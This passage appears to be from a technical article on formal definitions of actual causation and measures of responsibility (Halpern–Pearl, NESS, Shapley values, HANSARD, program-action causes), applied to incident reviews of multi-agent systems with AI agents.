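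For the deleted file, this procedure works without the variables AD and JD. The file was first missing at 02:00, so the job's run at 02:05 is excluded, and without the agent's call the file would have remained. For the timeout, the same procedure identifies the agent, because the setting first became 5 at 14:00. That is a sensible answer to "who introduced this value?" but a doubtful one to "why is this value in force now?" In CP-logic, a variable leaves its default value once and does not return, which suits a deletion better than a setting that several actors keep overwriting.

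### Necessary members of a sufficient set

The best-known rival to the counterfactual definitions is the NESS test, which comes from law. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a set of actual conditions that together were enough for the outcome. A condition can be a cause even if the outcome would have happened without it, as long as the rest of the set would not have been enough. The legal scholar Richard Wright coined the name in 1988, and the philosopher J. L. Mackie had proposed a similar idea in 1965.

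For the disabled account, the agent's block is a sufficient set by itself. Removing the block leaves that set empty, so the block is a cause. The sync's block is a cause for the same reason. For the storage account, any two of the three uploads form a sufficient set, but no single upload is enough, so all three are causes.

In cases of preemption, a set of conditions is usually counted as "sufficient" only if it describes a causal process that actually ran to its end. If "sufficient" meant only that the outcome always follows, the cleanup job's place on the schedule would be a cause of the missing file, because with the job scheduled, the file is gone by morning whatever the agent does. The same problem arises in one of Wright's examples, where Paula poisons Victoria's tea but Sharon shoots Victoria dead before the poison takes effect. A completed process would require Victoria to be alive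 when the poison took effect, or the file to still be there at 02:05 when the job ran. Both conditions are false, so neither the poison nor the job is a cause.

The NESS test already appears in work on auditing agents. Du and Chen prove that their two-part attribution test gives the same result as NESS on monotone models, in which an extra event can help produce the outcome but never prevent it. All the incident scenarios in their paper are monotone, as are the account and storage cases.

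Courts reach similar results by several routes. American courts have long held a person liable for one of two merging fires if that fire was a substantial factor in the damage. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, now treats each of several acts as a factual cause if each would have been sufficient alone. English courts sometimes require only a "material contribution". In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker fell ill after breathing silica dust from two sources, only one of which resulted from his employer's breach of duty, and the House of Lords held the employer liable. Criminal courts can be stricter. In *Burrage v United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to base a drug dealer's sentence on a death to which the drug had only contributed.

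### Two newer definitions

What "sufficient" means decides most of these cases, and Sander Beckers has tried to define it exactly. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, distinguishes three strengths:

- **Weak sufficiency**: the outcome follows if the other variables are left to their own equations.
- **Direct sufficiency**: the outcome follows whatever values all the other variables take.
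- **Strong sufficiency**: a chain of directly sufficient steps leads to the outcome. The variables along the chain form a network.

Each of the three kinds of sufficiency can apply in every context or only in the actual one, which makes six notions. An event can be necessary to a set in two ways: the set stops being sufficient if the event is changed to some other value, or if the event is dropped from the set. Combining these gives twelve definitions of causation. Beckers removes duplicates and one definition that nothing can satisfy, which leaves six.

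One of the six is the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, and this supports the definition better than a list of examples it handles well would. Beckers finds no comparable reading of the 2001 and 2005 versions, because their contingencies can include events that never took place.

He recommends a different definition. An event X = x causes an outcome if, together with some other conditions that actually held, it is sufficient for the outcome along a network, and if some other value of X, with the same conditions, would not be sufficient along any part of that network. In the account case, the agent's block is directly sufficient for the account being disabled, whatever the sync does, and the absence of that block is not. Each block is therefore a cause. In the deletion case, the agent's call is sufficient along the route through AD. The job's route through JD requires AD = 0, which did not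 hold, so the job is not a cause.

The philosophers Holger Andreas and Mario Günther test a candidate cause by adding it to a model, whereas counterfactual definitions start from everything that happened and take the candidate away. Their model has so many facts erased that the equations no longer determine whether the outcome occurs. To be a cause, the candidate must make the outcome follow when added, and the outcome must still follow if any of the actual facts are put back by intervention. A further condition excludes a candidate whose absence would also have produced the outcome.

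In the account example, they would remove both blocks and then add back only the agent's. The account is then disabled, so the agent's block is a cause. The sync's block is a cause for the same reason, and their definition also accepts the two blocks together as a cause. In the deletion example, adding back the agent's call makes the file disappear. Adding back the job's place on the schedule does not, when they also put back the fact that the job deleted nothing.

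| Definition | Disabled account | Deleted file | Timeout, with survival variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Halpern–Pearl | the pair, each block being a part | agent | job |
| NESS, requiring a completed process | each block | agent | job |
| Beckers | each block | agent | job |
| Andreas and Günther | each block, and the pair | agent | job |

The definitions agree about preemption, and their differences about the account are mainly in wording. Halpern later suggested treating "part of a cause" as a synonym for "cause", and Beckers does the same when he compares definitions. Under that convention, each block counts as a cause under all four definitions. The rival definitions still depend on the choice of variables, since without AV and JV they all treat the agent's write and the job's write alike.

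### The obedient subordinate and the switched route

Disagreement is sharper when one actor controls another. Rosenberg and Glymour, reviewing Halpern's 2016 book *Actual Causality* in the BJPS Review of Books, describe a gang leader who orders his men to join him in a murder. They all shoot at once, and any one shot would have killed the victim. The men shoot if and only if the leader does.

With one henchman, the equations are HS = GS and ED = GS or HS, where GS and HS stand for the leader and the henchman shooting and ED for the enemy's death. This case has the same structure as the account case in which the sync reads a flag the agent sets. The leader, like the agent in that case, is a but-for cause. Under the modified definition, the henchman is not even part of a cause, which Rosenberg and Glymour call "a morally intolerable result". They also show that the probability that the henchman's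 shot was a cause stays at zero even when obedience is only probable.

Halpern told the reviewers that he accepts the verdict, and they agree that it is right for machines. If one faulty component drives another, the repair is to replace the driving component. The same reasoning applies when a lead agent tells a subordinate agent to revoke a customer's access and also revokes it itself. Anyone trying to prevent a repetition should look first at the lead agent. But a report that named only the lead agent would omit a subordinate that carried out a harmful instruction and might do so again for someone else. NESS, Beckers's definition and Andreas and Günther's definition all count the subordinate as a cause, because its own action was enough for the outcome. The 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition also counts it as a cause.

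Responsibility need not follow causation exactly. One could hold the subordinate's operator accountable for poor safeguards whether or not the definition counts the subordinate's action as a cause. Rosenberg and Glymour complain that nobody has supplied a general principle for separating the two. Without one, an investigator using the modified definition would do well to list what each subordinate did, even when it is not part of a cause.

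Another objection concerns events that affect only how an outcome comes about. In the standard example, someone flips a railway switch, so a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, and the train arrives either way. Similarly, suppose an agent routes a purge request to worker 2 when it would otherwise have gone to worker 1, and either worker would have deleted the folder. If the test holds worker 1 fixed at "did not delete" and removes the agent's routing decision, the folder survives. Under the modified definition, the routing therefore caused the deletion.

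Andreas and Günther regard this as a problem of principle, since the pins that give the right answer in preemption cases give the wrong one here. Their definition excludes the routing because sending the request to worker 1 would also have produced the deletion. But the difficulty partly remains. If worker 1 can act only when it is online, and the model includes that fact, the equations match those of an ordinary preemption case. No definition that uses only equations and values can tell the two cases apart. Andreas and Günther reply that worker 2 must also be online, and that including this restores the symmetry between the two routes. For an incident report, it is clearer to say that the agent determined which worker deleted the folder but had no influence on whether it was deleted.

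*Dynamic Causality* (2023) argues that the modified definition gives counterintuitive results on some simple models, and offers a replacement that agrees with Halpern's definition on the widely discussed examples and is easier to compute. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) studies several decision-makers who act in turn with incomplete information. It proposes two properties that a definition should have in such settings and finds that the modified definition often violates them in simulated games of Goofspiel, a card game. Correcting for the violations changed the players' degrees of responsibility, and the maximum total change ranged from 50% to 112% depending on how the researchers computed responsibility. So the choice of definition can matter a great deal in long sequences of decisions, even if it hardly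 matters in a model with five variables.

Examples may not be able to settle the dispute. Beckers objects that there are "too many examples and even more intuitions". In later work, *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) starts from the purpose of statements about actual causes instead of from test cases. He argues that these statements help people communicate and learn a causal model efficiently, and he defines causation as counterfactual dependence in some simplified version of the model. His models also allow the same causes to have different effects on different occasions, which is a natural assumption for agents built on language models, since they can respond differently to identical inputs.

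### Ranking the alternatives by how normal they are

Some pairs of cases have the same equations but seem to call for different answers. Suppose an agent locks a file against deletion, and nobody tries to delete it all day. The file survives if it is locked or if nobody tries to delete it, so the equations are the same as for the disabled account, with "nobody tried" in place of the sync's block. The lock should then be part of the cause of the file's survival, but most people would say it made no difference.

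Halpern and Hitchcock call this the problem of isomorphism. They also describe a problem of disagreement, in which people who accept the same facts and dependencies can still name different causes. In their example, a neighbour fails to water a homeowner's flowers during a hot, dry spell, and the flowers die. The death depends on both the weather and the neglect, yet some philosophers hold that only the weather was a cause.

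Their solution is to rank possible situations by how normal they are. "Normal" can mean usual, or in line with a moral, legal or practical rule. In a simple version, a witness counts only if the situation it describes is at least as normal as what really happened. Oxygen is then not a cause of a forest fire that began with a camper's match, because a forest without oxygen is far less normal than the forest as it was. If attempts to delete the file are rare, the lock is not a cause either, because its witness describes a situation in which somebody tried to delete the file.

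A graded version ranks candidate causes instead of accepting or rejecting them, and the best cause is the one with the most normal witness. In the archived folder example, a person marked the folder and an agent then purged it. If a rule requires the agent to ask before purging, the witness in which it asks is more normal than the one in which the person leaves the folder unmarked, so the agent's purge is the better cause. If the person was not allowed to archive that folder, the person's action is the better cause.

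The drawback is that the answer now depends on the ranking as well as on the variables. For the former contractor's account, the witness is a situation in which nobody has placed a block. That situation is normal for accounts in general but abnormal for former contractors' accounts if company policy is to block them. Under the simple version, someone who ranks situations by policy would have to conclude that nothing caused the account to be disabled.

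Rosenberg and Glymour tested Halpern's successive versions on the case of Suzy and Billy and found that they all get wrong an answer that the plain modified definition gets right. A witness showing that Suzy broke the bottle must have Billy throwing and missing. Billy is an accurate thrower, so that situation is abnormal, and Suzy's throw no longer counts as a cause by itself. Halpern answered that the situation does not seem so abnormal, but Rosenberg and Glymour think this assumes the result he needs. A later version counts how many interventions a witness requires, but each variable pinned at its actual value counts as an intervention, so this version penalises a witness for agreeing with what really happened.

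The deletion case has the same weakness. In its witness, the cleanup job runs on time but leaves the file alone. The more reliable the job is, the less normal this scenario is, and the stronger the case for concluding that the agent didn't cause the deletion. That seems wrong, because the job's reliability has no bearing on which command removed the file. It is safer to find the causes first, without ranking scenarios by normality, and then use normality only to decide which causes deserve attention.

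### How people judge causes

Normality is better supported as a description of how people judge causes. In one study that Halpern and Hitchcock cite, by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, 18 students read about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left for an important message. The students rated how far each person had caused the problem, from −3 for "not at all" to 3 for "fully". The professor's average was 2.2 and the assistant's was −1.2, although both had done the same thing and the problem depended equally on each of them.

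The sample was small, but later studies have repeatedly found the same pattern when an outcome needs both actions. When either action would have been enough, the effect can reverse. Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Knobe found in 2017 that, in such cases, people saw an action as less of a cause when it broke a rule than when it was allowed. If both patterns hold in incident reviews, an agent that broke a rule would seem more like the cause in the archived folder case and less like the cause in the disabled account case.

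The number of contributors also matters. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) explains judgements about groups by two factors: how important a person's contribution seemed beforehand, and how close it came to making a difference to the result. If the agent's block is one of two on an account, it would have been decisive with one other block removed, whereas if it is one of ten, nine others would have to be removed. This predicts that people will hold each actor less responsible as the number of actors grows, even though the agent has done the same thing.

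People also consider character when they judge responsibility. In research on voting, Tenenbaum, Gerstenberg and others model this judgement as two processes, inferring what sort of person would act that way and assessing the person's causal role. A reviewer who already thinks an agent is careless may therefore hold it more responsible for a deletion than another reviewer would.

Whether an actor is a person or an AI system may affect people's causal judgments less than one would expect. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) includes an experiment that swapped the two roles. In one condition, an AI system told a person to make money, and the person independently decided to hack banks. In an earlier version, the AI system did the hacking. In both, participants attributed more causality, blame and foresight to whichever of the two did the hacking.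 Participants read short stories about deliberate crimes, so the result may not apply to an engineer reading logs of an accidental deletion.

If the reviewer is a language model, its judgements may differ from a person's. *Actual or counterfactual?* asked ten language models from three companies to assign responsibility to collaborators on a shared task, and compared the answers with seven existing models of human judgement. People consider how much effort collaborators made and how much they could have made, whereas the language models relied mainly on the force each collaborator applied. The difference appeared when the collaboration failed, which is when an organisation would want a review.

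Experiments like these can help predict how a review board will react to a case and which facts will sway it, but they cannot establish which definition is correct. When most people name the rule-breaker as the cause, they may be using the word "cause" properly or letting blame distort a factual judgement, and the ratings are the same either way. Halpern and Hitchcock deliberately leave open which considerations affect people's causal judgements and which should.

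No formal measure yet reliably predicts these judgements either. Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg note in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration* that little research has covered tasks in which people and AI systems take a series of interdependent actions, as they do in a shared system. In 2026 Saxena and colleagues compared human judgements of responsibility in sequential decisions by several actors with formal models of causal attribution. In *HANSARD*, a design for investigating harm by groups of agents, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) report that this study found no formal measure that consistently matched the human judgements. They therefore designed their system to report the evidence and the measure and leave the verdict to people.

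An organisation can apply the same separation to its own reviews. One group of reviewers could work out which action produced the change, without being told who had broken a rule, and another could then consider permissions, instructions and blame. That would keep the pen effect out of the causal finding while still letting rules affect what happens next.

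## Measuring how much each actor contributed

Once reviewers know which actions caused an outcome, they usually want to know how much each one mattered, which a yes-or-no verdict does not show. Suppose a server's disk fails its midnight check if it holds more than 100 GB. One night it holds 150 GB: 50 from a backup job, 40 from a user, 30 from an agent and 30 from system logs. Without the backup, the disk would have held exactly 100 GB and passed. It would still have failed without any one of the other three, but would have passed without any two of them. Under the 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition, all four contributions are causes, which is of little help to someone deciding what to move off the disk first.

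Chockler and Halpern make the same point using elections. If a candidate wins 11–0, each vote for the candidate is a cause of the victory, just as it would be in a 6–5 win. Yet each vote for the winner seems to matter more in the close election.

### Counting the changes that would make an event decisive

Their *degree of responsibility* of an event X = x for an outcome is

1/(1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other variables that have to change from their actual values before the outcome depends on X. The changes also have to pass the tests in the original Halpern–Pearl definition. An event that is not a cause has degree 0, and a but-for cause has degree 1 because nothing else has to change. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one more switch could alter the result, so each vote has degree 1/6. At 6–5, each winning vote has degree 1.

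For the disk, the calculation looks like this:

| Contribution | Other change needed | Total with it | Total without it | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, 50 GB | none | 150 | 100 | 1 |
| User, 40 GB | remove the agent's files | 120 | 80 | 1/2 |
| Agent, 30 GB | remove the user's files | 110 | 80 | 1/2 |
| Logs, 30 GB | remove the user's files | 110 | 80 | 1/2 |

The user stored more than the agent, but both have degree 1/2, because each would decide the outcome if one other event were removed. The degree measures how close an event came to deciding the outcome, which may have little to do with the event's size. It also falls as other actors contribute more, so each of ten blocks on an account has a degree of 1/10.

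The degree also depends on which variables the model includes. When Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, Suzy's throw has degree 1/2 in a model that contains only the throws and the shattering. If the model also records whose rock hit, her degree is 1, because holding Billy's miss at its actual value does not count as a change. Chockler and Halpern add that a modeller might rule out "Billy throws and misses" as unreasonable, which returns her degree to 1/2. In the deletion case, the agent's call has degree 1 if the model records which deletion took effect and 1/2 if it doesn't.

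This version does not carry over to Halpern's modified definition, which never sets an outside variable to a value it did not have, so there would be nothing to count. Halpern therefore counts something else in his 2016 book, *Actual Causality*, under the heading "A Naive Definition of Responsibility". Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017) restate the rule in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*. If an event is part of a cause, its degree of responsibility is 1/k, where k is the number of events in that cause plus the number of variables pinned to demonstrate it. If there are several such causes or witnesses, k is the smallest total among them.

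The numbers for the disk are the same as before. The backup is a cause by itself and needs no pins, so its k is 1. The agent's files and the user's files together form a cause, so k is 2 for each, and the logs belong to similar pairs. For the deleted file, the witness for the agent's call pins one variable, the job's failure to delete anything, so k is 2 and the agent's degree drops from 1 to 1/2. That is reasonable if the degree is meant to reflect how much the agent would have achieved by holding back, since the file was going to disappear anyway, but it misleads readers who take it to mean that the agent did only half of the deleting.

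Alechina and colleagues apply the measure to plans that several agents carry out together. If a plan needed five tasks and only one was left undone, that omission has degree 1. If all five were left undone, the five omissions together are the cause and each has degree 1/5. The degree of each omission falls as more tasks are left undone, so an organisation that tied penalties to it would penalise each member less for a collective failure than for an isolated one.

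### Blame as expected responsibility

The degree of responsibility assumes that everyone knows the facts and the equations. For actors who did not, Chockler and Halpern define a *degree of blame*. This is the average degree of responsibility that the action would have across the situations the actor considered possible before acting, weighted by the probability of each situation.

Suppose the agent in the disk case relies on an old inventory that lists the backup on another disk. On the information it has, three situations are possible at midnight:

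| Contents of the disk | Probability | Total with the agent's files | Agent's degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four contributions | 0.1 | 150 | 1/2 |
| Backup, user and agent, with the logs cleared | 0.1 | 120 | 1 |
| User, agent and logs, with the backup elsewhere | 0.8 | 100 | 0 |

The degree of blame is 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.15, much lower than the agent's degree of responsibility of 1/2. In the middle row, the agent has more responsibility even though the disk is emptier. With the logs gone, the other files come to only 90 GB, so the outcome depends on the agent's files.

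An actor's degree of blame depends on whose knowledge goes into the calculation. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it can kill patients with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 given what the doctor believed. A lawyer would argue that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have measured the patient's blood pressure, and the degree of blame is high given that knowledge. The same argument applies to the agent if it had permission to read the backup settings and its instructions told it to check before large writes. Reading the settings would have ruled out the last row of the table and left the other two equally likely, so the agent's degree of blame would rise from 0.15 to 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 0.75. Legal theories have also considered what a person believed after the event, when the harm itself is evidence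 of what the action could do.

No log contains these probabilities, so a person has to choose and justify them. Chockler and Halpern also deliberately left out the actor's intentions and alternatives, which they think a moral judgement would need. An organisation could use the measure to compare how foreseeable an outcome was for several actors, but a value of 0.15 doesn't show how badly anyone behaved.

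### Dividing one outcome among several actors

The degrees of responsibility in the disk case add up to 2½, so they can't be used to divide a repair bill, whose shares must add up to 1. The usual tool for division is the *Shapley value*, from the branch of game theory that studies how groups share what they produce together.

Let N be the set of n actors, and let v(S) be 1 if the contributions of the actors in S would by themselves make the disk fail, and 0 otherwise. Actor i's share is

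φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

with the sum running over every group S that does not contain i. The last bracket is the difference that i makes by joining the group. The fraction is the probability that, if the actors arrive in random order, exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Four contributions can arrive in 24 orders. The total exceeds 100 GB only once the backup and at least two others have arrived, because the other three come to exactly 100 GB without the backup, and the backup and the largest of the others, the user's files, come to only 90 GB. The backup therefore pushes the total over the limit whenever it arrives third or last, which happens in 12 orders, so its share is 1/2. Each of the others does so only when it arrives third, after the backup and one other, which happens in 4 orders, so each has a share of 1/6.

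These shares add up to 1 because in every order exactly one contribution takes the total over the limit. The degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1, because each comes from a separate comparison with its own changes to the other actors, and several events can be decisive in their own comparisons. The degree is useful for finding out how little else would have had to change for the agent's files to matter, while the Shapley value is useful for dividing a single loss into shares that cover all of it.

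The Shapley value has a serious weakness in preemption cases, because v depends only on the outcome, not on how it came about. In the deletion case, the file would be gone whether the agent ran alone, the job ran alone, or both ran. The agent and the job therefore get 1/2 each, although the job deleted nothing. Investigators can avoid this by first using a definition of actual causation to find the causes, then dividing the outcome only among the actors responsible for them.

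The shares also depend on what counts as one contribution. Suppose the agent had written the same 30 GB of data as two 15 GB files, and each file counted separately. The agent's total would still be 1/6, but the user's share would rise from 1/6 to 1/4 and the logs' share would fall from 1/6 to 1/12. It is therefore better to agree on the list of actors before computing the shares.

When outcomes are partly a matter of chance, someone also has to decide what the absent actors would have done. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that they would have done their best to prevent the harm. In their example, two self-driving vehicles approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. Had they braked, the first vehicle would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability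 0.6. The chance of a crash is then:

- 1 if neither brakes
- 0.6 if only the second brakes
- 0.2 if only the first brakes
- 0.12 if both brake

The Shapley formula gives the first vehicle ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and the second 0.24. The first vehicle gets more because its brakes were better, so its decision not to use them raised the risk more. The shares add up to 0.88 instead of 1 because Mu and Najib assign nobody the 0.12 risk that would have remained if both had braked. An agent working with an unreliable service could benefit from the same allowance.

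### Long sequences of decisions

The order of events made no difference to the disk, but in a long session each action may respond to the effects of earlier ones. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic study such sequences in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. Each decision-maker sees only part of the situation and follows a policy, a rule that selects an action, sometimes at random, based on the information available to that decision-maker at the time. The paper turns this into a structural causal model by putting all the randomness into the context. Once the random draws are fixed, every action and state is determined, so changing one action produces exactly one alternative history.

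One measure of an agent's responsibility is m/k, where k is the number of events in a cause plus its contingency, and m is the number of the agent's own actions in the cause. In the version based on Chockler and Halpern, the agent's degree of responsibility is the highest m/k among all the causes it took part in.

This version gives an agent a lower degree if it would have tried again after failing. In one of their examples, an assassin poisons a victim's water and would have done so at the next opportunity if it had not already been poisoned. Similarly, an agent with a retry loop might delete a file at 02:00 and be set to try again at 02:10 if the file is still there. Showing that the 02:00 deletion was a cause requires holding fixed the absence of a deletion at 02:10. That makes k equal to 2 and the agent's degree 1/2, whereas without the retry loop the degree would be 1. Triantafyllou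 and colleagues correct this by not counting the agent's own actions in the contingency, which restores the degree to 1. They also average over all the causes that the definition finds instead of using only the most favourable one, because an agent that appears in many causes had more power over the outcome.

They also change the definition of a cause. In another example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the water, and an assassin who has seen this poisons the wine. Had the antidote gone into the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water. The modified definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death, because the victim would survive if the antidote went into the wine and the poison stayed there. The researchers object that the bodyguard had no control over the result. Their definition requires that the cause and the contingency together contain nothing unnecessary, which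 excludes the bodyguard's choice because the assassin's action is already a but-for cause by itself. It also requires that any actor whose action is part of a cause would have had the same information in the alternative history.

They tested these ideas on a team version of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid cards for prizes. Two players following fixed rules faced two opponents who chose partly at random, with four to eight cards per hand. For each hand size, the researchers took 50 games that the fixed-rule team had failed to win and searched for sets of up to four actions that would have changed the result. In the six-card games, the team took 12 actions per game. Under the modified definition, two or more actions counted as parts of causes in at least half of these games, even though the player would have had different information in the alternative history.

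A five-card game that ended 0–0 shows how much the choice of measure matters. The search found 19 combinations of a cause and a witness, each of which would have turned the draw into a win. As the researchers included more of that information in the calculation, most of the responsibility moved from one team member to the other. In a real dispute between two actors' insurers, each insurer could choose a defensible formula that favoured its client.

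Exact degrees can also take a long time to compute. Alechina and colleagues prove that computing the degree is NP-complete even when no equation contains a "not", although it takes only polynomial time if every equation is a plain "and". *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) approximates the degrees with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples sets of changed actions and spends more computation on the promising ones. The method was tested on three card games, Goofspiel, Euchre and Spades, with 50 games for each setting and ten runs per game.

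With ten cards each, the method found the exact degrees within 420,000 simulated steps in Euchre and 350,000 in Spades. An exhaustive search of one game could take more than 10 billion steps in Euchre and 6.2 billion in Spades. In the largest version of Goofspiel, with 13 cards, the researchers could compute only lower bounds on the true degrees. The method reached those bounds in 96% of runs.

Those results assume that the investigator knows the random draws behind every decision. When Triantafyllou and Radanovic withheld the draws, the method had to guess ten possible sets from the recorded game and average the answers. More than 75% of runs then came within 0.25 of the correct degree for every player. An error of 0.25 is large on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly the difference between a but-for cause and an event with degree 3/4. More computing would not remove the error, because the record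 was sometimes compatible with several sets of draws that gave different answers. The researchers also knew every player's policy, but nobody can write down a language-model agent's policy as a short set of rules.

### Causes and the ability to prevent an outcome

Some researchers define responsibility by causation and others by whether an actor had a way to prevent the outcome. In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) connect the two definitions. They turn a structural causal model into a game in which each actor moves when its variable takes a value, after any actors it depends on. A strategy is an actor's or group's plan for its moves. Everyone else keeps following the model's equations, which include their reactions to those moves.

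In this game, if a group's actions are a but-for cause of an outcome, the group had a strategy that would have avoided it. The same is true for causes that need pins, once the pinned variables are held at their actual values. The agent and the sync could together have left the former contractor's account open by not placing their blocks, but neither could have done so alone. In the deletion case, the agent could not have saved the file in the ordinary game, but it could have if the job were held to deleting nothing.

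Kerkhove and colleagues also state the converse, that any group with such a strategy is a cause. Their proof of the converse does not check AC3, the condition that a cause contains nothing superfluous. The archived folder is a counterexample. The person who marked the folder and the agent that purged it could have saved it together, but each could also have saved it alone, so the pair is not a cause. The equivalence holds only if no smaller group had such a strategy.

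With that correction, investigators can use the result to look for but-for causes by finding the smallest groups that could have prevented the outcome while everyone else behaved as usual. It is less useful for preemption, because the investigator must already know what to hold fixed. The result applies only to models without chance or feedback loops.

### Removing an actor while others react

*HANSARD*, the August 2026 design by Sardianos and colleagues, proposes measures based on running a recorded session again. Let φ be the harm. The effect of an agent X is

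v(X) = P(φ) − P(φ | X suppressed)

where all the other agents can respond to X's absence, including by doing its work. Since the harm did occur, P(φ) is close to 1 in a faithful re-run, and v(X) is roughly the probability that removing X would have prevented it. This is a probabilistic but-for test.

The design handles backups and substitutes with a pinned effect. The investigator holds a set W of events at their recorded values and measures how much suppressing X then changes the probability of harm. Under the design, X is an actual cause if, for some W, this effect is reliably above a threshold declared in advance. The report also states how many other agents' inaction had to be pinned. Sardianos and colleagues do not convert this number into a degree of responsibility, because k in the formula 1/(1 + k) is the number of variables set to values they did not have, and pinned events keep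 their recorded values. Halpern's 2016 version avoids this problem by counting the pinned variables.

The pinned effect still misses overdetermination, because neither block on the disabled account has any effect alone, with or without pins. For such cases, the design compares what removing everyone would achieve with what removing each agent alone would achieve:

ρ = [ v(all) − Σ v(each) ] / v(all)

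The highest possible value is 1, which means that nobody's removal alone would have helped. Negative values mean that several agents could each have prevented the harm alone.

The paper defines ρ for AI agents only. Applying it to people and scheduled jobs extends the proposal, but it lets us compare the measures on the cases so far:

| Case | v(all) | v(each) | ρ | Shapley value | Degree, 2016 version |
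|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled account | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Archived folder | 1 | 1, 1 | −1 | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Deleted file | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1/2 each | agent 1/2, job 0 |
| Full disk | 1 | backup 1, others 0 | 0 | backup 1/2, others 1/6 | backup 1, others 1/2 |

The Shapley values are the same for the account and the folder, even though either actor alone could have saved the folder and neither alone could have kept the account open. ρ clearly distinguishes these two cases. However, ρ is 1 for both the account, which is a case of overdetermination, and the deleted file, which is a case of preemption. The pinned effects distinguish those two, because the agent has a pinned effect in the file case and neither actor has one in the account case.

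The disk shows a different problem. Its ρ is 0, although the backup was decisive and removing any one of the other three contributions alone made no difference. Sardianos and colleagues point out that ρ multiplied by v(all) equals the sum, over all agents, of the agent's Shapley value minus the effect of removing that agent alone. These differences are −1/2 for the backup and +1/6 for each of the others, so they cancel out. A reader would learn much more from the separate differences than from their total.

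The paper presents an architecture and reports no experiment. According to the paper, ρ is uncalibrated, and nobody has studied how it behaves when some parts of a system are redundant and others are not, as on the disk. Extending ρ to people is also difficult because v depends on how everyone else would have reacted. An investigator can read a scheduled job's code or run it again, but would have to guess whether a warning about a nearly full disk would have led the user who stored 40 GB to delete anything.

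## Finding causes in a log of interleaved actions

The models described so far have a fixed list of variables, each with one value. A log of several programs running at once is harder to put in that form, because the same action can occur many times and its effect depends on what came before. If a person marks a folder as archived and an agent then purges archived folders, the folder disappears. If the purge runs first, the folder survives, although the log contains the same two actions.

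Removing an action from a log is also harder than setting a variable to 0, because later actions may depend on its output. Suppose an agent asks a service for a list of old folders and passes the list to a purge tool. Without the request, the purge tool has no list, and the log does not show whether it would stop with an error, wait indefinitely or use some other list. Any method that removes actions from a log therefore needs a rule for what happens when a later action's input is missing.

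### Keeping only what was enough

One rule comes from computer security, for cases where several parties are each supposed to run a prescribed program and some of them don't. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) treats each running program as a *thread*, a sequence of actions with its own private memory. Each action is a local computation, sending a message to another thread, or receiving one. The log records a send and its matching receive as a single entry, so it shows which thread received each message.

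Their method starts from a log in which something went wrong, which they call a violation, and discards whatever was not needed to produce it. The *projection* of a log onto a thread is the ordered list of entries that mention that thread. A *projected prefix* is a shorter log in which each thread performs only an initial part of its original actions, and different threads can stop at different points. It preserves the order of actions within each thread and between threads that exchanged messages, but does not fix the relative order of actions in threads that did not communicate.

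In phase 1, the investigator looks for a projected prefix that meets two conditions:

- **Sufficiency**: every run of the same programs that begins with this prefix includes the violation, whatever the threads do afterwards.
- **Minimality**: no shorter prefix of it is sufficient.

Datta and colleagues call the result a *Lamport cause*, after Leslie Lamport's "happens-before" ordering of events in systems without a shared clock. Phase 1 discards what came after the damage, but it cannot remove earlier steps that made no difference. In one of their examples, a rule forbids sending the value 1. A program sets x to 1, y to 2 and z to 3, then sends x. The Lamport cause contains all four actions, although setting y and z did not contribute to the violation.

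Phase 2 removes y and z. The investigator chooses some of the remaining entries and replaces every other action with a no-op, which only lets its program continue and supplies a value if the program later uses the missing action's result. The chosen entries are sufficient if the violation occurs in every run that contains them, for every possible choice of those values. A sufficient set with no smaller sufficient set inside it is an actual cause. In the purge example, a no-op in place of the agent's request could return an empty list, and the folder would then survive, so the request is part of the cause.

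The paper proves that this procedure always finds a cause if the broken rule meets two conditions. It must be a *safety property*, meaning that some finite stretch of history breaks it for good, as with "nobody ever sends a 1". It must also be *reordering-closed*, meaning that the order of actions in threads that did not communicate does not affect whether a run breaks the rule. The proof cuts the log at the point where the rule is broken for good. Everything up to that point is sufficient to break the rule, so it must contain a minimal part that is also sufficient. For rules of this kind, the procedure therefore avoids the failure of the but-for test, which cleared both the agent and the cleanup job and left the damage without a cause.

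### Three notaries and a stolen password

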